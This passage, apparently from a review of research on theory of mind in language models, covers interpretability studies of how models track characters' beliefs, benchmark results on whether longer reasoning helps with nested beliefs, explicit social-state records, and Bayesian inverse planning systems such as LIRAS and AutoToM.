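where the vector q is computed from the later token, k from the earlier one, and d is their length. The IDs from the question act as a pointer and the stored copies as an address. When they match, the product is large and attention goes to the right drink. Unlike an associative scan, this method leaves most of the work until the question arrives.

#### Testing the steps

The evidence that the model fetches an ID first and the word afterwards is very clear. Prakash and colleagues paired a story in which the correct answer was coffee, the second drink, with one in which it was tea, the first drink. In 80 pairs of this kind, they copied the activations at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. When they copied a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in every pair, so the activations there contained the word itself. When they copied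 a layer between 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which was the first drink in the coffee story but the correct answer in neither. The activations at these layers therefore held the ID for "first drink" and not yet any particular word.

The researchers used similar swaps to locate the earlier steps. Swapping the activations at the two drinks in layers 33 to 38 made the model choose the other drink. Swapping those at the characters and containers had the same effect in layers 20 to 34, but only if the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the pointer and the address changed together and still matched, so the answer generally stayed the same, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

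#### When Bob can see Carla

The correct answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is "unknown" unless the story says that he can observe Carla. If it does, the model represents the sentence saying so with a visibility ID. Later tokens carry a copy of this ID, and the model uses it to look back at the sentence and retrieve information about Carla. The model can then attribute her knowledge of the cup to Bob.

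Prakash and colleagues tested this by transplanting activations from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which he could not. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the correct drink at layers 10 to 23. Replacing those at the question had the same effect after layer 31. Between these ranges, the researchers had to replace both, as expected if a pointer at the question has to match an address at the visibility sentence. They suspect that the model retrieves Carla's ordering ID, but they cannot confirm this with stories that have only two characters.

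#### What the lookbacks explain

The successful swaps are strong evidence that the model uses a particular method, because they produce answers that a model relying on surface associations would not be expected to give. But the stories are very simple, and Prakash and colleagues used only ones that the model had answered correctly. Nothing changes after Bob and Carla pour the drinks, so a character can lack a belief but can't hold a false one. They also found signs of the same steps in BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story and has false beliefs, but the IDs there occupied different parts of the activations.

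The three models also handled stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks when no character could see another, but none did so reliably once the story specified who could see whom. Tracking who can see whom is the part of the task that most resembles theory of mind. The remaining steps match people to containers and drinks, and would work equally well for a question about who poured what.

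### Beliefs, photographs and program variables

When a character has a false belief, the model has to choose between what the character thinks and what is true. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied this choice in Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. In a typical example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is red.

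Steele and colleagues found a small part of the activations that controlled which colour the model gave for Anna's belief. The same part controlled the colour in answers about reality almost as strongly, with 87 to 95 percent of its full effect. It therefore stores a colour but doesn't determine whether that colour is the real one or the one Anna believes. Another part of the activations, at the end of the question, determines this, and they call it a router. Copying the router from a text about a different object switched the answer between Anna's colour and the real one in every test, and never brought in the colour from the other text. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96 percent to zero.

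In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour words classified with perfect accuracy whether a colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. But the part of the activations that supplied the answer's colour did not encode this distinction, so relying on the probe alone would have led to the wrong place.

Models sometimes confuse what a person believes with what is true. *Mechanist* (2026) gives the example of James, who believes that the 2026 World Cup final takes place in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model may answer Los Angeles when asked where the final takes place, or New Jersey when asked where James thinks it does. *Mechanist* found such errors in models from several families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude.

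#### A test without minds

If these mechanisms are general, they should also work on problems that don't involve minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, tested this with three kinds of problem, mostly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and it moves to Juniper Lane after she leaves. In the second, a photograph shows the truck where it used to be. The third uses Python code, in which "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of a list, while "b = a" only gives the same list a second name. If the program later changes a, the copy keeps the old value, much as Alice keeps her old belief.

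Sahin and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a different prompt. Heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether a belief, photograph or copy was out of date, regardless of the answer. Heads in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. The effects of the first group correlated strongly across the three kinds of problem (0.76 to 0.90).

They could also transfer the "out of date" signal from one kind of problem to another. Signals from photograph stories changed answers about beliefs 111 percent as much as signals from belief stories did, and signals from Python code changed them 75 percent as much. The transfer was weaker in other directions. Signals from code had only 23 percent of the usual effect on photograph questions, so the signals overlap only partly.

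In people, one brain region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which many neuroscientists take as evidence of dedicated machinery for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no counterpart in the two models they studied, though they do not rule one out. They suggest that the "out of date" signal determines whether the model uses the old value or the current one, and that the model then finds the right word through a lookback.

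This evidence suggests that the models represent a simple false belief as an earlier value linked to the character who still holds it. This works when a belief depends only on who saw what. It would also explain why skill at tracking closed states might help with such questions, since models use some of the same attention heads to handle a copied variable in a program. Sahin and colleagues did not test desires, intentions or second-order beliefs. In a preliminary result from Steele and colleagues, a separate router appeared to handle second-order beliefs in one 14-billion-parameter model.

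### Desires and intentions

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, looked for desires and intentions as well as beliefs, using negotiation and persuasion dialogues. In the negotiations, two people divide up food, water and firewood. The researchers ran a dialogue through Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, took the activations from one layer, and inserted them into a second copy of the same model. They then asked the second copy a question, such as how much each speaker wanted each item. They call this causal tracing, but like a probe, it only shows whether an answer can be extracted from the activations.

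These are the percentages of correct answers about the first speaker in the negotiations, using activations from Llama-3:

| Layer | Belief | Desire | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 37 | 13 |
| 2 | 25 | 41 | 14 |
| 6 | 23 | 39 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 22 | 6 |
| 24 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

Li, Shi and Deng conclude that the model represents mental states mainly in its early layers. A simpler explanation is that early activations still closely reflect the words of the dialogue, so the second copy may be working out the answer for itself. Activations from layer 0 worked almost as well as those from layer 2, even though the first copy had done hardly any processing by layer 0. The belief studies, by contrast, found the important steps in the middle layers or later.

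The second half of *CoSToM* steers these early layers. Zhu and colleagues had added a fixed direction to the activations, whereas *CoSToM* trains a small set of additional weights, called LoRA adapters, on correct answers to questions about mental states. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. After this training, the second copy could extract much more. Accuracy on the first speaker's desires rose from 2 to 51 percent at layer 24 of Llama-3. In the persuasion dialogues, accuracy on the persuader's desires rose from 51 to 99 percent at layer 2. Identifying the persuader's desires may not require much inference, however, since Qwen2.5 scored 98 percent without this training.

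The researchers then had people and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, rate the replies that the models wrote at 100 points in the negotiations. The scores for Llama-3, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Judge and method | Use of theory of mind | Coherence | Negotiation strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: no training | 0.165 | 0.430 | 0.460 |
| People: adapters in many more layers | 0.310 | 0.535 | 0.560 |
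| People: *CoSToM* | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.595 |
| GPT-5.1: no training | 0.179 | 0.441 | 0.472 |
| GPT-5.1: adapters in many more layers | 0.297 | 0.542 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5.1: *CoSToM* | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.571 |

The largest gains are in how well a reply appears to take the other person's mind into account. On strategy, human raters scored *CoSToM* only slightly above the wider adapters, and GPT-5.1 scored it no higher. This fits the objection that the training changes the style of the replies more than the inference behind them. In one example, Alice is unsure about buying an electric violin and asks what professionals think. The untrained model calls her Bob, which is the other speaker's name. The *CoSToM* version gets her name right, sympathises with musicians who love their wooden violins, and mentions a friend who plays classical violin. This reply is much better, but writing it takes little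 insight into what Alice in particular believes or wants. Measuring whether the other person accepts a better deal would be more convincing than measuring how considerate the reply sounds.

### What models infer about their users

A chatbot also forms beliefs about its user, which may be wrong. In an early study from 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues reported using probes to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. But the conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, and Garg found that a classifier that only counted short sequences of characters or words in them reached 92 to 98 percent. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model had inferred anything.

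Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used real conversations and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user and treated the probabilities it assigned to the answers as its picture of that user. They then trained a system to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers. When these numbers were inserted into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, the copy had to give the same answers. This tests whether the information can influence answers, as well as whether it is present.

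Probes trained on prompts in which users openly described themselves scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored about 0.7 on them. Editing the 128 numbers changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer about the chosen attribute 78 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a random edit. The edits also changed 37 percent of answers about other attributes, so they were not very precise. Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's representation of its user's intent affects how readily it refuses requests.

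That picture of intent has only two values, benign and adversarial. The experiments show that it influences the model's behaviour, but they do not trace how the model arrives at it, whereas Prakash and colleagues did trace Bob's belief about the bottle. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that such tracing is difficult partly because models do not store their inferences about a user at any fixed place in the text.

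## Whether longer reasoning helps with questions about other minds

The file-lock agent made far fewer mistakes when it reasoned before each command. Gong and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps as much with questions about people. They compared five reasoning models with four that answer directly, all from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 and its direct-answer model V3 from the same base model. Each Qwen3 model can run with its thinking mode on or off.

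The models took three multiple-choice tests. Hi-ToM is the test with the pear and the five people. ToMATO asks what the speakers in a conversation believe, want, feel, intend and know, up to the second order. ToMBench covers a similar range of mental states in short first-order stories. These are the percentages of correct answers, first without reasoning and then with it:

| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
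|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

In every pair, the reasoning model scored higher on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO, although o3 was only half a point behind GPT-4o on ToMATO. The largest differences were on Hi-ToM, where the reasoning model scored higher or lower depending on the pair. R1 began to do poorly on Hi-ToM when the questions involved nested beliefs. It scored 76 percent to V3's 65 on first-order questions, but only 20 percent to V3's 61 on fourth-order questions.

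Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning itself hurts performance on complex social questions. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were mostly very long, most commonly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent on Hi-ToM at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69.3 percent at its highest, though the setting made almost no difference on the other two tests. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent.

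They then tried a more flexible way to stop the thinking, called Slow-to-Fast. It ends the thinking when the model is about to write "wait" for the third time, because this word usually begins another round of checking. On Hi-ToM, this raised the score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, from 57.1 to 70.1 percent, and that of Qwen3-8B from 48.1 to 55.7 percent. Qwen3-32B's score hardly changed. The effects on the other tests were mostly small.

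Some reasoning did help. V3 improved from 66.5 to 72.3 percent on Hi-ToM when prompted to think step by step. Of 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly both with and without thinking, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend that models learn to adjust the length of their reasoning to the question.

### The 2,048-token limit

A simpler explanation for much of this, which Gong and colleagues do not discuss, is that R1's responses were cut off before they reached an answer. They limited the models' output to 2,048 tokens wherever the settings allowed it. English text has roughly four to four and a half characters per token, so a response reaches this limit at about 8,000 to 9,000 characters, which is where R1's errors cluster. A response cut off mid-reasoning contains no answer and would normally count as wrong.

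A limit on output tokens could produce every result about length. Harder questions lead to longer traces, so the model would reach the limit more often as the belief order rises. If the limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, a higher effort setting would use up more of the available tokens. Stopping a model's thinking early would then appear to help, because it guarantees an answer. Qwen3-32B did best on Hi-ToM when the researchers stopped its thinking at 2,000 tokens. The supposedly unlimited run had almost as many tokens available, but nothing forced the model to answer before they ran out.

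This is an inference from the published settings, and nobody has tested it directly. Gong and colleagues do not report how many responses ended without an answer, a count that would largely settle the question. The closest available check is a comparison with Du, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Active Confusion Expression in Large Language Models*, who ran many of the same models on Hi-ToM with a limit of 8,192 tokens:

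| Model | Limit of 2,048 tokens | Limit of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 55.8 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 58.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 68.0 | 88.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1 | 69.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.3 | 43.3 |

With a higher token limit, the reasoning models scored 8 to 27 points higher, while V3 and the Qwen3 models without thinking hardly improved or did slightly worse. R1 now beat V3, and Qwen3-8B did much better with thinking than without. R1 used 7,710 tokens per question on average, and the two Qwen3 models in thinking mode used between 3,300 and 3,800, so a limit of 2,048 would have cut off many of their reasoning traces. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two studies also used different temperatures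 (a setting for how random the output is). GPT-4o also gained 9 points, although it doesn't write a long trace.

The limit probably doesn't explain everything, because a trace may be long because the model can't find the answer. Du and colleagues compared 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from R1 and found that the wrong ones were longer and contained more words such as "tricky" and "confused". Some traces looped endlessly, so a higher limit would not have let them finish. Zhou and colleagues gave several models 100 Hi-ToM questions, and R1 scored 42 percent, compared with 66 for GPT-4o, 81 for o3-mini and 87 for o1. If R1's answers in that experiment were complete, the low score reflects a weakness in R1 that not all reasoning models share.

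Hi-ToM's answer key adds some noise to all these scores. Each of its 600 questions appears twice, with different prompts, and *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the two copies have different official answers for 138 questions, including 55 of the 120 fourth-order ones. A model that always gives both copies the same answer can therefore score at most 77 percent on the fourth-order questions in the full set.

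### Results from 2026

More recent models do much better on nested beliefs. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 80 Hi-ToM questions of each order. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 71 percent of the fourth-order questions correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 84 percent and Qwen3.5-27B 85 percent. The paper varied reasoning effort only for its own method, in which the model works out one character's view at a time. With that method, GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly at low, medium and high effort, and Gemini 3 Flash rose slightly, from 97.3 to 98.5 percent. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, but neither model showed the decline seen in o3.

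You and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models. In September 2026 they tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on new stories, in which each further level of belief depends on a different event. (Many of Hi-ToM's nested questions can be answered from a single event.) The models had to write their answers without seeing any options. Their average percentages of correct answers were:

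| Belief order | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 20.0 | 39.3 | 60.5 |
| Fifth | 21.9 | 34.8 | 57.9 |

The results for direct answers also include versions of the stories written as dialogues, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Longer reasoning therefore clearly helps current models with deeply nested beliefs. Twenty people who took part of the test without being able to reread the stories got 7 percent of the fourth-order questions right.

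A very long trace isn't always necessary, however. In Du and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97 percent on Hi-ToM using only 892 tokens on average. According to *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), small models can also reach high accuracy after training, even though their traces become much shorter.

### Answer options

Gong and colleagues also suspected that the answer options interfered with reasoning. They removed the 15 options from Hi-ToM and had the models name the container themselves. R1 improved from 54.9 to 69.1 percent, and Qwen3-8B with thinking from 48.1 to 62.9. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B fell from 55.7 to 51.0.

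In the traces, reasoning models searched for a justification for one option after another instead of working through the story, a pattern called option matching. This may well hurt accuracy, but going through 15 candidates also uses tokens. If removing the options shortened the traces, fewer of them would have reached the token limit, which would account for some of the improvement.

Their second intervention, Think-to-Match, keeps the limit on "wait" but also hides the options until the model has finished thinking and is about to answer. It helped on Hi-ToM but not on the other two tests, whose questions are more open. In one ToMBench story, Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children on a playground. Without the options, the model guessed that the smile might signal agreement to go to the park. This was reasonable, but none of the four options mentioned the park. A question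 like this has many plausible interpretations, and the model needs the options to work out which was intended, so hiding them removes part of the question.

The effect of providing answer options also differs greatly between newer models. You et al. compared models' written answers with their choices from seven options, without extended thinking. The options raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 34 to 92 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34 to 44 percent, made no significant difference to GPT-6 Sol's, and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 36 to 30 percent. A multiple-choice score may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a model would do without the options.

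The researchers looked for the reason in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. In each story, they blocked the model's attention to the paragraph that determined the answer and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. For Qwen3-32B, it fell by 12.5 without answer options and by only 4.0 with them. The model evidently relied less on the story when it had options, perhaps because it could eliminate some of them. Both models had thinking turned off, so the result shows that options can partly substitute for reading a story, but not that reasoning models are especially prone to this.

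### Altered stories

A model that understands a false-belief story should still get it right when small details change. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3 often failed after seemingly trivial changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new questions on the same principles, in case newer models had seen the originals in training. They tested Claude with thinking on and off, along with three other reasoning models. With half points allowed, Claude's results add up to 10 out of 14 with thinking and 7 without. Claude had perfect scores on the classic Sally and Anne stories both with and without thinking.

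In one question, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes", and then reads the label. With thinking turned off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it replied that Jake had packed the toys and written the label himself, and changed its answer.

de Haan and colleagues take examples like this as a sign that the model already had the ability it needed, but did not use it reliably. On their account, training with reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find a line of reasoning that it could have found before, and does not give it a new form of inference. They build on work by Yang Yue and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with the base models from which they came using a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with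 probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 20 percent chance of solving a problem on each try will solve it at least once in 20 tries about 99 percent of the time. If training only makes models more robust, a reasoning model should have a clear lead over its base model with one try (k = 1), and that lead should disappear as k grows. The reasoning model should solve some questions about beliefs that the base model never solves, however many times it tries, if training adds a new form of inference.

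de Haan and colleagues propose this test for theory of mind but did not run it. Claude with thinking turned off is also not a base model, since it has been through the same training as Claude with thinking. So their explanation is plausible, but 14 questions and a single on-off comparison cannot establish it. What they do show is that reasoning helped Claude most on the altered questions, where a familiar answer was most likely to mislead it.

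Almost every model failed when the story used a transparent container instead of a closed one, or placed the object on top of something instead of inside it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is away. Because the flower is in plain view, Adu would see it as soon as he came back. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. The researchers suggest that the question requires picturing the room. But a model would make the same mistake if it recognised a famous puzzle and repeated the usual solution, in which case the extra reasoning would only elaborate on the wrong pattern.

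They also reprinted results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues that show a related problem. On reworded Sally and Anne stories, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy on false beliefs from 62.5 to 99.5 percent. Its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5 to 28.5 percent, so the average stayed at 64. The additional reasoning seems to have made the model expect a false belief even when there was none. With o1, more effort raised the average from 67.8 to 73 percent, mainly because the model did better on true beliefs.

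### Whether each step can be checked

Gong and colleagues attribute the supposed harm from long reasoning to theory of mind being only weakly verifiable. A model can check each step of a calculation before it goes on, but it has no such check for a step such as "she is probably embarrassed", so further reasoning may add errors and replace a correct first impression. For example, if each step is right 98 percent of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of 10 steps is entirely right 82 percent of the time, but a chain of 50 only 36 percent.

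Their own results fit this explanation poorly. Long reasoning seemed to do the most harm on Hi-ToM, where every belief follows from fixed rules and the model can check each step against the story. ToMBench asks about emotions and intentions, which are much harder to check, but the reasoning model did better in every pair. Even on a particularly hard part of ToMBench, thinking raised the scores of three Qwen3 models by one to three points, according to *Social-R1* (2026).

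ToMATO fits the explanation better, since its questions cover similar mental states and the reasoning models did worse in every pair. But much of the loss was in second-order questions. When thinking was turned on, Qwen3-8B's score on questions about desires rose from 83 to 84 percent for first-order questions but fell from 70 to 57 percent for second-order ones. Since both kinds are about desires, the nesting, or the longer reasoning it requires, may matter more than whether the model can check its steps.

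Gong and colleagues also read through incorrect traces and sorted the mistakes into five types:

- **Evidence:** the model chooses a red basket because it sounds plausible, although nothing in the story supports it.
- **State tracking:** it updates Owen's belief after a move that happened when Owen had already left.
- **Perspective:** it confuses what A knows with what A thinks B believes.
- **Discourse:** it treats somebody's claim about an object's location as a fact that everyone now accepts.
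- **Common sense and causes:** it treats an ordinary exchange as a negotiation and invents motives to match.

Only the last type clearly involves motives that the text leaves open. A model could catch most of the other mistakes by rereading the story. The researchers did not count how often each type occurred, so the list cannot show that unverifiable steps were the main problem. A direct test would use the same story and amount of reasoning to compare a question with a checkable answer, such as where a woman thinks her ring is, with one about why she hid it.

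Reasoning traces often read like a conversation between several voices, in which one proposes an answer and another objects with "wait" or "alternatively". This may help a model find its mistakes, but it is not evidence that the model is tracking another person's mind. The same voices appear in traces about algebra, where nobody's beliefs matter. The voices also share the same information, whereas theory of mind depends on keeping apart what different people know. A model can therefore produce a long debate about what a character believes and still fail to account for the character having left the room.

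## Writing the social state down explicitly

Before it starts to reason, a model can write down what each person has seen, which helps keep it from losing track of who has left the room. The model can then refer to this separate record of the social state, and a researcher can check it for mistakes.

### Records of who saw what

Zhou and colleagues designed a format for such records called S³AP. It divides a story into time steps, each containing the state of the surroundings and what each person observes and does. A person's beliefs, wishes and feelings are included with their observations and labeled as private. One language model, the parser, converts the story into this format without access to the question. A second model then receives the story, the record and the question.

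Suppose Mia, Omar and Lena have agreed to have dinner on Saturday. Lena goes out to take a call, and Mia tells Omar that she has moved the dinner to Friday. Lena comes back and asks what to bring on Saturday. A record of this invented conversation could look like this:

| Step | State | Mia | Omar | Lena | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three are in the room; dinner is on Saturday | Observes all of this | Observes all of this | Observes all of this | Lena goes out |
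| 2 | Mia and Omar are in the room | Saw Lena leave; privately prefers Friday | Saw Lena leave; privately expects dinner on Saturday | Observes nothing in the room; privately expects dinner on Saturday | Mia tells Omar that dinner is on Friday |
| 3 | Dinner is on Friday | Knows that Omar heard her | Heard Mia; privately expects dinner on Friday | Heard nothing; privately expects dinner on Saturday | Lena returns and asks what to bring on Saturday |

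The second model only has to read one cell to find out which day Lena has in mind. The entry about Mia's preference is a guess, because she never gives a reason for the change.

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on five tests, with and without records written by OpenAI's o3. The models reasoned step by step in both conditions. The table gives the average percentages of correct answers:

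| Test | Material | Without record | With record | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | stories like Sally and Anne's | 87.3 | 92.5 | 6 of 7 |
| ParaToMi | the same kind of story, reworded | 83.7 | 90.4 | 7 of 7 |
| Hi-ToM | nested beliefs | 74.9 | 77.4 | 4 of 7 |
| FANToM | conversations that people join and leave | 38.5 | 49.6 | 7 of 7 |
| MMToM-QA | people looking for things at home | 57.0 | 59.8 | 6 of 7 |

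The records helped in 30 of 35 cases, and in the other five the score fell by two points or less. The average gain on Hi-ToM is small and could be due to chance. FANToM scores are low because a model has to answer every question about a conversation correctly to get credit for it. OpenAI's o1 improved most on this test, from 41.5 to 62.3 percent, a gain of about 21 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a 51 percent improvement, which is relative to the starting score.

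Part of that gain came from having o3 write the records. When o1 wrote its own, it scored 52.8 percent on FANToM, so about half of the improvement remained. With its own records, o3 improved from 54.7 to 64.2 percent on FANToM but did slightly worse on ToMi and Hi-ToM, where it had made few mistakes without them. The parser also received instructions about each test's rules, such as that people who leave a conversation can't hear it. The published prompt for answering questions doesn't include these instructions, so they may also account for some of the gain.

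The record's format hardly matters. On 100 ParaToMi questions, GPT-4o scored 85 percent without a record, 88 percent with a JSON record, and 89 percent with the same content in a bulleted list. The size of the answering model may matter more. Qwen3 models with 32 and 80 billion parameters improved by 13 and 14 points on ParaToMi when given o3's records, while two much smaller ones improved by one or two points. A good record evidently does little for a model that can't reason with it. Similarly, an accurate table of locks helped the file-lock agent less than its own reasoning did.

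Larger models mostly fail earlier, when they write the record. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 ParaToMi questions that o1 got wrong even with records it had written itself. They traced about 80 percent of the errors to the records and 8 percent to the reasoning that followed.

### Predicting a reaction before acting

A model in a conversation can use the same format to look ahead. In Foresee and Act, a method from Zhou and colleagues, the model first drafts an action, such as an offer. A second model predicts the next social state, including how the other person might react to the action. The first model then revises its draft using this prediction.

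They tested this on 100 difficult role-plays from SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which characters with private goals talk to each other. GPT-4o always played the other character, and an evaluator scored how well the model achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. The best combination of acting and predicting models scored 18 percent higher than the acting model alone. Most other combinations improved by less, and some stayed about the same or got worse. Llama 4 did not always benefit from predictions that helped other models. It was a much weaker negotiator than GPT-4.1 (4.52 against 6.04), but its predictions were just as useful.

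The method has done less well with newer models. *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 90 of the role-plays, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the negotiator, GPT-6.1 Terra as its partner and GPT-6.2 Sol as the judge. Foresee and Act raised the score only from 3.44 to 3.58, or 4 percent. This may be because the method predicts a single reaction, and the model revises its offer to suit that reaction even when a different one is just as likely.

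### Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

The record of Lena's dinner depends on a story that shows who heard what. When only a person's actions are visible, as in the game with the tiger, Bayesian inverse planning infers the likely beliefs and goals behind them, using a model of how beliefs and goals lead to actions.

Suppose a woman wants either tea or coffee, with a probability of 0.5 each. One cupboard contains the tea and the other the coffee, and she is right about which is which with probability 0.9. She opens the cupboard that she believes contains what she wants with probability 0.9, and otherwise opens the other one by mistake. An observer who knows where everything is sees her open the tea cupboard:

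| Goal | Her belief | Probability beforehand | Probability that she opens the tea cupboard | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | right | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| Tea | wrong | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Coffee | right | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Coffee | wrong | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The probability that she wants tea is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The remaining 0.18 is the probability that she wants coffee, split evenly between her opening the wrong cupboard by accident and her having the cupboards mixed up.

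The observer has learned a lot about her goal but nothing about her belief, which is still right with probability 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. If she now mentions that she wanted coffee, only the last two rows remain, and the probability that she had the cupboards mixed up rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Suppose instead she looks inside, closes the door and opens the other cupboard. She now knows where everything is, so a coffee drinker would switch cupboards with probability 0.9 and a tea drinker with probability 0.1. The probability that she wants coffee rises to 0.18 × 0.9 / (0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1), or about 0.66.

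#### LIRAS

Researchers long had to write such models by hand for every new situation. LIRAS, a system by Ying and colleagues, uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to read a scene's description and write a small program with the rules of the environment and the goals and beliefs the person might have. The language model also translates the pictures into the program's terms, one grid square at a time. A planning algorithm then estimates how useful each action would be for each goal and belief, and an inference program does the equivalent of the table above.

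Besides the film about lunch trucks, the tests included an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain to collect packages, and players looking for gems in mazes with locked doors. These are the correlations with people's average judgments:

| Judgment | o3 | LIRAS | LIRAS without the inference program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs about lunch trucks | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Student's tastes | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
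| How much the astronaut values packages | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| How hard the astronaut finds each terrain | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| Player's goal, single-use keys | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Player's goal, reusable keys | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Goal of two players working together | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On two further versions of the maze, o3 and LIRAS were within 0.05 of each other. The last column gives Gemini's results when it had the same written model of the scene but had to estimate the answers itself. It did very badly in most cases, so in these tasks it was not enough to write the state down; the calculation also had to be done outside the language model.

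In one maze, a player heads for a blue key in the top right corner. If each key opens only one door, people think she most likely wants gem B, because she would have taken a nearer key for any other gem. If keys are reusable, the blue key opens both doors on the way to gem A, so people consider A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's judgments changed in the same way, but o3's changed in the opposite direction. It rated the two gems about equally likely with single-use keys and chose B with reusable ones.

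#### AutoToM

LIRAS needs a grid and a list of possible actions. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies inverse planning to ordinary stories and also lets the system choose which variables to include. GPT-4o picks out the person in question and arranges the events on a timeline. It then proposes a minimal set of mental variables, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that link them. The system combines these estimates by the rules of probability. Unlike LIRAS, it has no planner, so the language model itself estimates how likely someone with a given goal is to take a given action.

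AutoToM scores each candidate model M for a question q by

U(M, q) = −H(q) − 0.02 × |M|,

where H is the entropy of the answer's probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, and |M| is the number of mental variables. If the score is below −0.693, the system adds a variable or goes back another time step.

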